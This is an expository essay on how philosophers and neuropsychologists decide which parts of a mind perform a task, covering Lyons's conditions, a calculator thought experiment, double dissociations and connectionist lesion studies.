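# Criteria for identifying which cognitive mechanism computes a task

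## The question: which parts of a mind perform a given task

A cognitive mechanism is a part of the mind, or an organised group of parts, that carries out a mental task, such as recognising a face or parsing a sentence. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain mental abilities largely by describing such mechanisms, so they need a way to tell which parts belong to a given mechanism. Philosophers of cognitive science have proposed several criteria, but these give different results in many cases, and some include groups of parts that no working scientist would count as a single unit.

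Cognitive scientists often posit a mechanism, usually called "theory of mind", to explain how people work out what somebody else believes, but hardly anyone posits a driving mechanism to explain how people drive cars. In *On Inferring Mechanisms In Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd looked for a principled reason to treat the two abilities differently, and found problems with each of the four he tried.

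Evolution is the obvious candidate for explaining why reading other minds would have its own mechanism and driving would not. Reading other minds may well have helped primates to survive and find mates, whereas driving can have played no such role. Byrd objects that language looks like a clear case of an ability with a mechanism, yet so few primates have it that a convincing evolutionary story is hard to tell. That objection is not very strong, since a trait can matter a great deal to the evolution of the one species that has it. Reading text is a harder case, because writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a brain region for it. *Repositioning Cognitive Kinds* (Roige Mas, 2022) describes a region in the left half of the brain that comes to specialise in letters and printed words as a person learns to read. In illiterate adults the same region responds to faces, and that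 response weakens once they learn to read. If reading has a mechanism, then driving cannot be ruled out just because it is recent and learned.

If an ability has a mechanism whenever disrupting some brain network disrupts the ability, then almost every behaviour has a mechanism. Belief attribution meets this test, because people attribute mental states differently when experimenters disrupt the right temporo-parietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear. But some disruption of the brain would surely impair driving too, and another might impair only lane changing. Defining an ability's mechanism as whatever causes it is also too broad, since every behaviour has causes and "mechanism" would then mean no more than "cause".

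On Byrd's last candidate, what counts as a mechanism depends on the investigation. Researchers who disrupt brain areas with magnetic pulses may notice that the noise of each pulse makes people blink. They will leave the noise out of their account if they are studying the brain's part in behaviour, but may include it if they are studying how noise affects reflexes. This fairly describes what scientists do, but it is not yet a criterion, because nobody has said how a thing must relate to an investigation to count as a mechanism. Byrd concludes that any support for the intuition about driving is not obvious.

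The question is hard partly because cognitive scientists use the word "mechanism" for two different things, which Roige Mas separates. One is a stable system that persists when idle, as the system for recognising faces does during sleep. The other is a repeatable chain of causes that exists only while it runs. Her example is placebo pain relief, in which a patient's expectation of getting better dampens activity in brain regions that respond to pain. The relief is real and scientists can trace its causes, but no stable system in the brain is dedicated to producing it. She calls the assumption that a system must underlie every separable function the "Not-The-Liver Fallacy", a phrase she takes from Bedford. Driving may be a similar case. Vision, memory, planning and control of the limbs all contribute to it, and there may be no further system dedicated to driving. Researchers still need a way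 to tell a stable system from a temporary chain of causes.

### Tasks and substrates

A *task* is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a system carries out. Addition maps a pair of numbers to their sum, and face recognition maps a view of a face to a person's identity. A task differs from a biological purpose. Roige Mas points out that a clock and an air conditioner both take up space in a flat, though neither is there for that. Similarly, a brain circuit may carry out a mapping that never benefited its owner's ancestors. Tasks must also be stated carefully. Detecting a face, identifying whose it is, reading its expression and reading its lips are four different mappings, even when all four start from the same retinal image.

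A *substrate* is any collection of physical or functional parts that someone suggests performs a task. The suggestion doesn't have to be a good one, so a random handful of neurons can be a substrate, as can a well-chosen brain network. A *cognitive system* is a substrate that is a real component of the mind, and the criteria are meant to determine which substrates are cognitive systems.

What a mind computes is a separate question from which of its parts compute it. In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) points out that a person can add 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and so on without end, presumably using the same mathematical faculty each time. ("Faculty" is the old word for a basic power or part of the mind.) So there are bound to be far more abilities than faculties, and even a complete list of abilities would not determine what the faculties are. People who agree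 entirely about what a mind can do may still disagree about its parts. Fodor gives the example of speech. Everyone grants that humans can talk, but some hold that talking is just general intelligence at work.

Fodor argued against positing one faculty for each ability, because abilities that look different may have the same cause, and a single ability may come from several causes acting together. He used memory in chess as an example. Strong players remember the positions of pieces on a board much better than they remember other things, but this advantage disappears when the arrangement makes no sense. Fodor's explanation is that people in general remember what they understand, so the players' skill does not imply a separate memory system for chess.

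Different mechanisms can perform the same task, even when the task is exactly defined. One calculator might multiply by looking up the answer in a stored table, and another by adding repeatedly. Within the table's range, both give the same output for every input, so they perform the same task, and we can't tell from the inputs and outputs which parts of each calculator do the multiplying.

### A device with four parts

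A small machine that we can understand completely lets us state the problem without uncertainty about the facts. The machine adds two numbers, multiplies two whole numbers, and reports the temperature of the room. It has four parts.

- A, the adder, takes two numbers and gives their sum.
- L, the loop, multiplies by calling A repeatedly. Given 3 and 4, L starts a running total at 0, sends the total and a 3 to A, stores the sum that comes back as the new total, and stops after four calls. The totals run 3, 6, 9, 12, so the machine works out 3 × 4 as 3 + 3 + 3 + 3. L keeps the total and the number of calls, but it cannot form a sum of two numbers itself.
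- T, the thermometer, turns a voltage from a sensor into a temperature reading. It exchanges nothing with A or L.
- P, the power supply, feeds current to the other three and computes nothing.

A user who only wants a sum can send two numbers straight to A, and L then stays idle.

Four parts can form fifteen non-empty collections (2⁴ − 1), and each could be proposed as the substrate for any of the three tasks. A brain has astronomically many such collections, and dividing it into finer parts produces even more. Most of these proposals are silly, but it is harder to say in general terms why. Four kinds of wrong answer deserve names, because any good criterion has to exclude them all.

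Suppose someone groups A with T and calls the result a component that "adds or reads temperature". This is a *disjunctive component*, and its task is a *disjunctive task*, one made by joining unrelated tasks with "or". Let *f* be the function that takes a pair of numbers to their sum, and *g* the function that takes a voltage to a temperature. Let *h* be the function that applies *f* when the input is a pair of numbers and *g* when it is a voltage. *h* gives exactly one output for each input, so it is as much a mapping as *f* or *g*, and A and T together compute it without error. If A and T together are not a real component, the definition of a task alone can't explain why. A similar grouping in a brain would combine a face recogniser with an unrelated circuit for moving the foot. Philosophers call such a grouping *gerrymandered*, meaning that only the theorist's description unites its parts.

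A different mistake is to identify A, L and T together as what performs multiplication. This is a *component with surplus parts*. The task is a natural one, and the collection can do it, since it returns 12 when given 3 and 4. But T plays no part in producing the 12. Being able to perform the task is therefore too weak a requirement, because adding idle parts to a collection that can multiply doesn't stop it from multiplying.

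Cutting away too much leaves a *fragment*. The standard example is L alone, proposed as the part that performs multiplication. Without A, L never gets a sum back, and its running total stays at 0. A researcher looking for the part peculiar to multiplication would still pick L, because L is active only when the machine multiplies, while A is also active when the machine only adds.

Finally, naming the whole device for every task doesn't identify which parts did the work, because the answer would be the same for adding, multiplying and reading the temperature. The answer is true in a sense, since the machine does add and multiply, just as a whole person recognises a friend. Fodor similarly remarked that it is the organism that sings or dances, and that it does so in virtue of the operation of its various faculties. We can therefore credit the whole and still ask which of its parts did the work.

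The power supply is a harder case than any of these, because every task depends on it even though it computes nothing. Much the same is true of a brain's blood supply.

### From faculties to modules

The idea that the mind has distinct parts that do different work is far older than cognitive science. Fodor describes faculty psychology as the view that explaining mental life takes many fundamentally different kinds of psychological mechanism. In its most familiar version, which he calls "horizontal", the faculties include memory, judgement and attention, and each serves every subject matter. Plato, for example, compares memory to an aviary in which all of a person's pieces of knowledge fly about together. The neuroanatomist Franz Joseph Gall (1758–1828) divided the mind by subject matter instead. He posited an aptitude for music, another for mathematics, and so on, each with its own organ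 in the brain and its own memory and judgement. He argued that if there were only one memory, a person would remember everything equally well. Fodor admired Gall's idea but thought this argument fallacious, since one faculty may be strong in one use and weak in another. Gall also believed that the shape of the skull reveals the size of the organs beneath it, and the phrenologists who followed him ruined his reputation. *Faculties and Modularity* (Hufendiek and Wild, 2015) traces a wider decline of faculty psychology. Followers of David Hume explained thought by the laws that link one idea to the next, introspective psychologists studied only conscious experience, and behaviourists did without inner powers altogether. Critics also objected that faculties explain nothing, just as an "aquatic faculty" would not explain swimming.

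Inner mechanisms became respectable again in the 1950s, largely because of the computer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs meant to imitate human reasoning, and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to infer the grammar of their language without some innate knowledge. Psychologists could now describe an inner part by the information it processes, which partly answered the old complaint about empty explanations. In Hufendiek and Wild's account, the "modules" of recent cognitive science are the successors of the faculties, but are finer-grained and mostly unconscious. Faculty psychologists had relied on intuitive differences between, say, imagining and remembering, whereas cognitive scientists argue that speech perception must be a distinct ability because brain damage can destroy it and leave the others intact. Proposed modules now include speech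 perception, face recognition, mind-reading and even the detection of cheats. Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Selected Modules*, proposes to start from the loosest everyday sense of the word, "isolable functional sub-component". Applying such a broad definition depends mostly on what counts as "isolable" and on what makes something one sub-component rather than two, or only part of one.

Present-day criteria for identifying these parts differ. In 2001 the philosopher Jack Lyons proposed three conditions: specialisation, isolability and unitariness. In *Precis of perception and basic beliefs* (2010), he uses the notion of a cognitive system to say which beliefs count as perceptual. Many neuropsychologists look for parts that damage or experiment can alter independently of each other, and the psychologist Saul Sternberg uses a more general form of this test. Fodor identifies modules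 chiefly by the restricted information they can use, while evolutionary psychologists such as Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, appeal to the purpose for which a system evolved. The philosopher Carl Craver counts a part as belonging to the mechanism for an activity if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes the part.

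## Lyons's three conditions: specialisation, isolability and unitariness

Neuropsychologists often think of a cognitive system as a kind of mental organ, which has its own job, works more or less independently of other organs, and forms a single unit. In *Carving the Mind at its (Not Necessarily Modular) Joints* (2001), Lyons tried to make these loose ideas exact as the conditions of specialisation, isolability and unitariness, respectively. He wanted his notion of a system to cover more than the modules Fodor had described, hence "not necessarily modular" in the title.

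Each condition relates a substrate to a task. A piece of brain is therefore isolable or specialised only with respect to a particular task. It may be isolable with respect to one mapping from inputs to outputs but not another. A substrate that meets all three conditions for the same task is a cognitive system for that task.

### Specialisation

On Lyons's definition, a substrate specialises in a task if and only if the task is "an exhaustive specification of the cognitive input/output function" that the substrate computes. This means the substrate computes the task and nothing else cognitive. The word "cognitive" excludes by-products, such as the heat that brain tissue gives off. Bergeron quotes this definition in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture* and uses it in his own account of specialised brain areas.

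Lyons's sense of "specialise" differs from the everyday one, in which a specialist has a narrow field or an unusual skill. A system that reasoned badly about every subject would still specialise in reasoning, as long as it did nothing else. Its evolutionary purpose is also irrelevant to whether it specialises.

Lyons needs the condition to exclude systems that are too large. Without it, the whole brain could count as the system for recognising faces, even though recognising faces is only a tiny portion of what it computes.

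Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that Paul Broca linked to speech in 1861, does not meet the specialisation condition for speech production. According to the studies that Bergeron cites, it also takes part in processing musical structure, handling objects and putting actions in order, so "producing speech" does not describe everything it does. A more abstract description might, since the area may perform the same sequencing operations on whatever information it receives. In that case, it would specialise in sequencing rather than speech.

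One route through the dual-route cascaded model, a computer model of reading aloud by Max Coltheart and his colleagues, meets the condition. Along this route, the visual features of a printed word activate units for its letters. These units activate the word's entry in a store of spellings, which activates an entry in a store of pronunciations, which activates the word's sounds. Bergeron counts the whole route as specialised for recognising printed words and converting them to sound, because some part of that work is going on whenever any part of the route is active. He adds that there may be no single brain area, or even network of areas, that is specialised in the same way.

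That remark uses Bergeron's own rewording of Lyons's definition: a system specialises in some work if and only if it does that work, or part of it, whenever it or any part of it is cognitively active. Bergeron takes the two wordings to be equivalent, but the device from the previous section casts doubt on that. The adder A and the loop L work together to multiply, and a user can also send 2 and 5 straight to A and get 7. Adding is part of how the device multiplies, so A with L specialises in multiplication by Bergeron's wording. By Lyons's wording it apparently does not, because A with L also delivers sums, which "multiplies two numbers" does not cover.

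Taken literally, then, Lyons's definition implies that the device has no system for multiplication, which can't be what he wanted. His 2010 summary suggests a reading that avoids this result. There he defines a cognitive system as an "isolable virtual machine" that has a cohesive task and needs nothing else to carry it out. In computing, a virtual machine is made of organised operations rather than particular pieces of hardware, and several can run on the same chips. The device's multiplying machine would consist of L's steps together with the additions that A performs when L calls it. When a user sends numbers straight to A, a different virtual machine runs that only adds. On this reading, multiplication exhausts what the multiplying machine computes. The reading also excludes the power supply, because supplying current is not one of the multiplying machine's operations.

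### Isolability

A substrate is isolable with respect to a task if and only if it performs the task "and could do so even if nothing else computed any (cognitive) functions". The second half is a counterfactual meant to exclude fragments, which appear to perform a task but depend on something outside them for part of the computing.

If A is the device's proposed system for addition, we test its isolability by supposing that L and the thermometer T compute nothing. The power supply P still runs, because it never computed anything. A still receives 3 and 4 and returns 7, so it is isolable with respect to addition.

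The fragment from the previous section, L alone, is not isolable with respect to multiplication, because L gets no sums back when A computes nothing.

A with L passes. With the thermometer silent, L makes its four calls, A answers each of them, and the total climbs to 12.

These results mean that two systems can share a part, since A is the whole system for addition and half of the system for multiplication. The same is probably true of vision, where the systems for recognising faces and other objects both seem to rely on the same early analysis of simple visual features. A substrate that left out this analysis could not get from a view of a face to a person's identity, so it would not be isolable with respect to that task. The system for recognising faces must therefore include some parts that are also used to recognise chairs. A researcher who looks only for tissue that responds exclusively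 to faces will find a fragment of the system, just as L is a fragment of the multiplier.

Isolability requires more than detachability. *The Mind is a System of Selected Modules* illustrates the everyday sense of "module" with a hi-fi, whose components a customer can buy separately. An engineer could unplug L and connect it to a different adder, so L is a separate component in this everyday sense, but it still can't multiply by itself.

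The condition allows other parts of the mind to supply a system with inputs or power, so long as they do none of its computing, if we read Lyons's counterfactual the way Bergeron reads his adaptation of it. Bergeron turns Lyons's definition into a relation between pairs of systems and uses speech as an example. Broca's area puts speech sounds in order, while the superior temporal sulcus stores and processes the representations of those sounds. If the sulcus stopped working, Broca's area would have no speech sounds to order. Bergeron holds that it could still do its sequencing, meaning that it has the right machinery and would use it if the same information arrived some other way.

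### Isolable systems that use outside information

Isolability differs from *encapsulation*, which restricts what outside information a system can use, though people easily confuse the two. Stokes and Bergeron, in *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, define a module as encapsulated if it cannot, while processing, access or compute over information held in other components. Isolability requires only that a system could do its task without other systems computing anything, so an isolable system may still use their results when they are available.

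Speech perception, for example, draws on vision as well as hearing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes. In the McGurk effect, a person who hears the syllable "ba" while watching a speaker's lips form "ga" will often hear "da". But people also understand speech over the telephone, when they can't see the speaker's lips. A system that identifies syllables from sounds can therefore do its task without visual information, even if that information changes its output when available.

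In reading, the outside information comes from a later stage of the same process. People identify a letter more easily when it is part of a word than when it isn't, a finding Bergeron credits to Reicher in 1969. In the dual-route model, this happens because the store of spellings sends signals back to the letter units. Partly active letters activate words that contain them, and those words then strengthen their own letters and suppress the rest. The letter units therefore use information about whole words. The model also predicts that damage to the store of spellings will impair the letter units, and experiments have confirmed this.

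Whether the letter units are isolable depends on the task. Readers can identify a letter that appears by itself, and the letter units can plausibly do this from visual features alone. If the task is to identify letters with the extra accuracy that a surrounding word provides, the letter units are not isolable, and the smallest substrate that could be would include the store of spellings.

### How far may the imagined situation be from the actual brain?

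Lyons's definition relies on the word "could", so its results depend on which situations count as possible. Suppose that only the face system computed anything in a living brain that otherwise stayed as close as possible to the way it is. The visual pathway leading to the face system would have shut down, so the face system would receive no input and recognise nobody. By this standard, very little in the brain would be isolable beyond the first stages of sensory processing.

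Allowing any situation that the laws of physics permit creates the opposite problem. An engineer could build an adder into L, and L could then multiply without A. The requirement that a substrate also actually perform the task helps a little, since it rules out a random clump of neurons that surgeons might in principle rewire. But it doesn't clearly rule out L, which does deliver the products in the working machine.

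Lyons's best reply is to hold the substrate's inner organisation fixed and vary only its surroundings, much as an engineer tests a component on a bench. She leaves the component unchanged and powered, stops everything else from computing, and feeds in the task's inputs in their usual form. A face system tested this way would receive a recording of the signals that normally reach it. L would not receive a built-in adder, because that would change L itself. This reply fits well with Bergeron's talk of having the right machinery.

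A harder version of the objection concerns what may count as an input. If the information a component needs may come from any source, someone could supply L with its sums. L receives 3 and 4 and sends out 0 and 3, and a clerk writes back 3. L sends out 3 and 3, the clerk writes back 6, and after two more exchanges L outputs 12. L seems to be isolable with respect to multiplication after all, though nobody has altered its insides, and the same trick would work for nearly any fragment of any system.

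Lyons can answer that the task determines which inputs the tester may supply. Multiplication maps a pair of numbers to their product, so the tester may give L only the 3 and the 4. The clerk's additions are also ruled out, because the definition forbids any computing outside the substrate. A tape of the replies 3, 6, 9 and 12 could replace the clerk, but it would only work for this one problem. If L had to multiply 5 by 2, it would make two calls, receive 3 and then 6 from the tape, and return 6 instead of 10. A library of tapes with a way to pick the right one for each problem would amount to a multiplication table, and the table would do the multiplication.

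This suggests a rule for distinguishing support from computing. Outside help is part of the computing if it isn't one of the task's inputs but must vary with them for the output to be correct. The sums that L needs are part of the computing because they differ for every pair of numbers, while the current it needs is the same for all of them.

The drawback of this reply is that a theorist whose preferred region fails the test can usually find some narrower task for which it passes. L alone, for example, is isolable with respect to the different task of taking a pair of numbers and a series of returned sums, and producing a series of requests and a final total. That is a fair description of a controller, and an engineer might well call L one.

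Research on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, shows how this might happen. Michael Petrides proposed in 1996 that one area at the side of the frontal lobe retrieves items from memory and a second area, higher up, recodes them in abstract form and keeps track of them. In one task that requires such tracking, a person sees the same set of pictures in a new arrangement on every trial and must point each time to one not yet chosen. Bergeron notes that the upper area can't recode anything if the lower one can't retrieve it first. The upper area by itself is therefore not isolable with respect to choosing a new picture each time, though if Petrides is right, it probably is isolable with respect to recoding and maintaining items that arrive from elsewhere. Both conclusions may be correct, but each needs its own evidence, and a claim that a region is isolable means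 little until its author states the inputs and outputs.

The line between support and computing is also less clear in brains than in the device. Many neurons respond properly only when other regions keep them at a certain level of readiness. Steady background stimulation is much like the device's electric current. But attention can raise and lower that stimulation according to what a person is looking at, so that it varies with the task's inputs. Lyons's definition does not specify how much such variation makes a supporting region part of the system, and intuitive judgements are not much use here because the question comes up for most of the cortex.

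### Unitariness

Specialisation and isolability alone would allow a theorist to combine two genuine systems and count the pair as a third. For example, a system for recognising faces and a system for understanding speech together compute a function that maps views of faces to identities and sounds to words. This function covers everything the pair computes, so the pair specialises in the joint task. Each system can do its share while the rest of the brain is inactive, so the pair is also isolable. Lyons added unitariness to exclude such combinations, and the section on gerrymandered components examines how well it succeeds.

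Lyons has described the required cohesion in two ways. In the comparison with a mental organ, the cohesion is internal to the system. In the 2010 definition, it applies to the task, which must be "functionally cohesive". The following definition is reconstructed from both descriptions and is not Lyons's own wording from 2001. A substrate is unitary with respect to a task if we cannot divide it into non-overlapping smaller substrates that each handle their own share of the task's inputs or outputs unaided and together cover the whole task.

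The reading route in the dual-route model meets this condition. None of its parts (the letter units, the store of spellings and the store of pronunciations) can convert even one printed word to sound without the others. The adder and the loop also meet it, since L needs A for every product except those for which it never calls A, such as 3 × 0.

A calculator that multiplies by looking up answers in a stored table is unitary, as it should be, but only because, under the reconstruction, the pieces cannot share parts. The rows all depend on one mechanism that finds the right row. If we divide the table, only one piece can keep that mechanism, and the others will no longer return anything. Without the ban on sharing, the table might seem to be a mere sum of hundreds of tiny systems, since each row handles one pair of numbers.

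Broca's area may well fail the unitariness condition. Anatomists traditionally identify it with areas 44 and 45 on Brodmann's map of the cortex, and more recent work has found differences in structure and connections within it. Bergeron considers the hypothesis that its subregions perform different kinds of operation. If they do, he thinks it would make more sense to call each subregion specialised for its own operation than to call the whole area specialised for several. If the subregions also worked without one another's help, the whole area would fail Lyons's unitariness condition. The evidence is not yet conclusive, because the subregions may instead perform the same type of operation at different levels of a hierarchy.

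The number of systems can depend on whether cohesion is required of the task or of the parts. Each half of the brain receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. Suppose, for simplicity, that each half detected edges without exchanging anything with the other. Detecting edges is a very cohesive task, so there would be one system if cohesion were required of the task, but two if it were required of the parts, as in the reconstruction. One advantage of the reconstruction is that researchers can investigate which parts work together. The other version needs a standard for when a task is cohesive, and without one a theorist can only go by how similar the inputs and outputs seem.

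### Why a cognitive system need not be a module

Lyons holds that every module is a cognitive system but that some cognitive systems are not modules. The first claim is plausible because something must already be one part of the mind to have the usual marks of a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine such marks from Fodor's account, including speed, encapsulation and automatic operation. Max Coltheart makes the connection explicit by defining a module as a cognitive system that is specific to one domain, a definition Butterfill (2007) discusses in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*

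The converse is false because none of the conditions requires these marks. A system could meet all three conditions even if it were slow, took years of practice to acquire, or constantly used information from outside itself. Lyons points out that his theory, unlike Fodor's theory of modules, does not require perceptual systems to be innate and so allows for perceptual learning.

His terminology later became looser. Lyons (2009) writes of a "cognitive system, or 'module'" as if the two were the same. The book uses such systems to explain which beliefs are perceptual. In *Unencapsulated Modules and Perceptual Judgment*, Lyons (2015) argues that a module need not be encapsulated. Stokes and Bergeron disagree. They argue that a theory of modules that keeps encapsulation conflicts with evidence that people's beliefs affect what they perceive, while a theory that drops it loses most of its explanatory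 power and may no longer be about modules.

Most of this dispute is about what should be called a "module", and Lyons can stay neutral on that in his 2001 account. If Stokes and Bergeron are right, an unencapsulated system is still a cognitive system, but not a module. Part of their argument does affect his account. They regard encapsulation as the basis for treating modules as parts that can break down separately, and a system that takes in information from everywhere may well perform worse after damage anywhere. Lyons can grant this, because isolability is about what a system could do if it still received its inputs, but he has to accept that some real systems will never break down in isolation.

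### Distinct systems and disjoint systems

Brain injuries are a main source of evidence about cognitive systems, and Lyons's 2003 paper on lesion studies is relevant to what can be inferred from such injuries. Two systems are *distinct* if they are not the same system, and *disjoint* if they have no parts in common. Some patients recognise objects normally but not faces, while others recognise faces but not objects. Bergeron, who cites Lyons on this point, accepts that such a pair of cases suggests two distinct systems but thinks it would be unreasonable to infer that they are disjoint, because both evidently use the same early visual analysis.

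The device has two distinct but overlapping systems. A is the system for addition, and A and L together are the system for multiplication. Destroying L abolishes multiplication but spares addition. Destroying A abolishes both, so no damage to these parts could abolish addition and spare multiplication. Someone who counted two systems only if each ability could be lost without the other would therefore miss one of them.

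Spared abilities tend to be better evidence of isolability than lost ones. If addition survives the destruction of L, L is not needed for addition, and the remaining parts must include whatever does the adding. If destroying a part eliminates multiplication, that part may have done some of the computing, or it may only have carried inputs or supplied power. Even a spared ability gives only partial support, because no injury disables every other part of the brain while leaving a single system running.

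## Systems as parts that can be damaged or changed separately

Many neuropsychologists count two systems as distinct if damage can impair either one without impairing the other. Their evidence comes mostly from people with brain injuries. A patient who has lost one ability but kept another shows a *single dissociation*. If a second patient has the reverse pattern, the two show a *double dissociation*. This criterion compares two systems, whereas Lyons's isolability condition is about whether one system could do its task alone.

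Neurologists were collecting such cases in the nineteenth century. Broca's patients, who had damage towards the back of the left frontal lobe, understood speech fairly well but could not speak. Carl Wernicke's patients, who had damage to the upper rear part of the temporal lobe, could speak but understood little. Medler and colleagues (2005) describe the two groups as a classic double dissociation.

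The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, while discussing the finding that damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Showing that the same patients can still tell things apart by touch would not prove that this part of the brain is specifically visual, because sight might be the more fragile of two abilities that both depend on the temporal lobes. Karl Lashley had found a similar difference in fragility in rats. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, but a simpler maze habit survived the loss of as much as 50 per cent. A rat that had lost 30 per cent would therefore show a single dissociation, even if both habits depended on the whole cortex. Teuber thought that a second injury elsewhere that impaired touch and spared sight would be "conclusive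 proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion still would not follow by logic alone.

### From brain areas to mental components

From the 1960s, cognitive neuropsychologists used double dissociations to study the components of the mind rather than the areas of the brain. They dropped Teuber's requirement that the two injuries be in different places. According to Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, they assumed that the mind has somewhat independent components, that all healthy people have the same ones, and that brain damage can remove or weaken components but cannot add new ones. Max Coltheart calls the last assumption "subtractivity". It allows for patients who recover an ability by using their remaining components in a new way.

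An early success concerned memory. In the 1960s the dominant view was that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. This view was consistent with the case of a patient known as HM. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he scored six forwards and five backwards on a test of repeating strings of digits. The patient KF, who had damage to his left parietal lobe, could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet he committed new material to long-term memory normally. If everything had to pass through short-term memory, his long-term memory should have suffered too. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice later recalled telling Elizabeth Warrington, who had described the case to him, that it was "theoretically impossible". The two cases favoured models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses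 the store used for repeating digits.

Shallice analyzed this kind of reasoning at length in 1988, and some philosophers and psychologists have since built it into their definition of a module. Bergeron quotes Carruthers as writing in 2006 that a module, in the weakest sense, can be just a "dissociable functional component".

### What the dissociation of faces and objects licenses

Some patients have lost the ability to recognize faces but not objects, and others have lost the ability to recognize objects but not faces. This is a standard example of a double dissociation. Both tasks need early visual analysis, so damage to that would impair both. Damage to the processes that only face recognition needs would impair only face recognition, and the same holds for object recognition.

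On this explanation, we can conclude only that the face system (E with F) and the object system (E with O) each have at least one part that the other lacks. We cannot infer the size of E from the patients' performance, which would be the same if E made up nine-tenths of each system. We also cannot infer that F is used only for faces, since it might also help people tell one bird or one handwriting from another. Researchers would have to test those abilities separately.

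Even this modest conclusion depends on excluding a simpler explanation, in which one system performs both tasks and the patients differ only in how badly it is damaged. Shallice showed that a double dissociation does not exclude this explanation if it is defined only as each patient doing better on a different task. Suppose that performance on task 1 holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A patient with moderate damage might score 95 on task 1 and 70 on task 2, and a patient with severe damage might score 5 and 20. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the second does the reverse, although there is only one system. But the first patient outscores the second on both tasks. Shallice therefore wanted each patient to outscore the other on one of the tasks. If damage never improves performance, a single system damaged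 to different degrees cannot produce that pattern. HM and KF meet this stricter standard, because HM was better at repeating digits and KF was better at long-term learning.

A double dissociation does not guarantee two systems in any interesting sense. Shallice gives the example of two people with blind spots in different places. One can see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the opposite pattern. This is a perfect double dissociation, but nobody would say that the cells serving 9 degrees and those serving 15 belong to different systems, because they do the same work on neighbouring patches of the scene. Applied literally, the criterion divides the visual system into as many systems as there are groups of cells that an injury could destroy separately.

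### Changing a process without damaging it

Sternberg's criterion of *separate modifiability* extends the idea beyond injury. Two processes are distinct if each can change while the other stays the same. To show this, an experimenter looks for one factor that affects only the first process and another that affects only the second. These factors can be ordinary features of a task, so the experimenter can study healthy people and needs no assumptions about how brains respond to damage.

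In the simplest case, each process has its own measure. Often, however, both processes contribute to a single measure, such as total response time. Suppose that people see a clear or blurred digit on a screen and have to say either that digit or the next one up. With invented but realistic figures, the average times might be as follows.

| | Say the digit shown | Say the next digit |
|---|---|---|
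| Clear digit | 400 ms | 500 ms |
| Blurred digit | 450 ms | 550 ms |

Blurring adds 50 milliseconds whichever rule people follow, and the harder rule adds 100 milliseconds whether or not the digit is blurred, so the effects are *additive*. We can check this by subtracting the times in the two intermediate conditions from the time in the hardest condition, then adding the time in the easiest one: 550 − 450 − 500 + 400 = 0. We should expect this result if people first identify the digit and then choose what to say, with blurring affecting only the first process and the rule only the second. The total time is then the sum of two durations, each of which depends on one factor.

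If the time in the hardest condition were 620 milliseconds instead, the same sum would give 70. Blurring would add 50 milliseconds under the easy rule and 120 under the hard one, so the factors would *interact*. The obvious explanation is that both factors affect at least one of the same processes.

Both inferences can be wrong. Two separate processes may still produce an interaction, for example if blurring slows identification and also degrades the input to the next process. Additivity depends on the scale of measurement. If we convert the times in the table to responses per second, blurring lowers the rate by 0.28 under the easy rule (from 2.50 to 2.22) and by 0.18 under the hard rule (from 2.00 to 1.82), so the same data now show an interaction. We have good reason to prefer the original scale for response times, because the durations of successive processes add up. That reason does not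 apply to many other measures, including the percentage of correct answers, or to processes that overlap in time.

### Double dissociations in networks without separate modules

Shallice himself complained that researchers had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate systems as "almost having the force of a logical inference". The main evidence against doing so comes from connectionist networks, computer models made of many simple units whose connections change in strength as the network learns. Researchers can delete some of the connections and test the damaged network much as they would test a patient.

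Davies's general reply to these simulations is that neuropsychologists infer separate systems as the best explanation of the patients' performance. Other scientists infer theories from data in the same way, and this kind of inference never ruled out every alternative. The networks provide new explanations, which researchers then have to compare with separate systems. How much of the original argument survives depends on how good the new explanations are.

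Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, studied a network that reads printed words aloud by way of their meanings. One set of connections runs forward from the spelling and produces a rough version of the meaning, and a second set forms a loop that refines it. Both sets contribute to every word, so no part of the network is reserved for concrete words such as "table" or abstract ones such as "truth". But removing 20 per cent of the forward connections from the spelling units severely impaired the reading of abstract words and left concrete words relatively intact, while removing 70 per cent of the connections in the loop harmed concrete words more. According to Davies's account of the study, this happens because concrete words have more features of meaning, so the network learns to refine them more strongly. They can therefore recover from a poor rough version, but they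 are harmed more when the loop is damaged.

This result shows that a double dissociation does not imply a separate module for each task. It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that the system has parts that differ in some way relevant to the two tasks, because the forward connections and the loop do different jobs. A researcher who knew only the patterns of impairment would correctly infer that the network has two components but would misidentify what they do. Individual lesions complicate even this inference. Random damage to either set of connections could produce either kind of impairment, so a single patient's impairment would be a poor guide to which component was damaged.

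Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, used a network without even this division of labour. It had 130 input units, 200 intermediate units and 160 output units, and it learned to form the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. Before damage it got 99 per cent of regular nouns right, 97 per cent of regular verbs, 90 per cent of irregular verbs and 77 per cent of irregular nouns. Juola and Plunkett then damaged the network 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3 per cent of its connections, and expressed each score as a percentage of the undamaged network's score.

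Most of the damaged networks were moderately impaired, but a few did surprisingly well or badly on a given type of word, and the scores formed a lopsided bell curve. Some lesions left irregular nouns largely intact and badly impaired regular verbs, while others did the reverse, though every lesion was equally severe. Juola and Plunkett conclude that a double dissociation may be just the two tails of a bell curve. They compare the researcher to a neurologist in an emergency ward who sees many patients with uninteresting symptoms and publishes the few striking cases.

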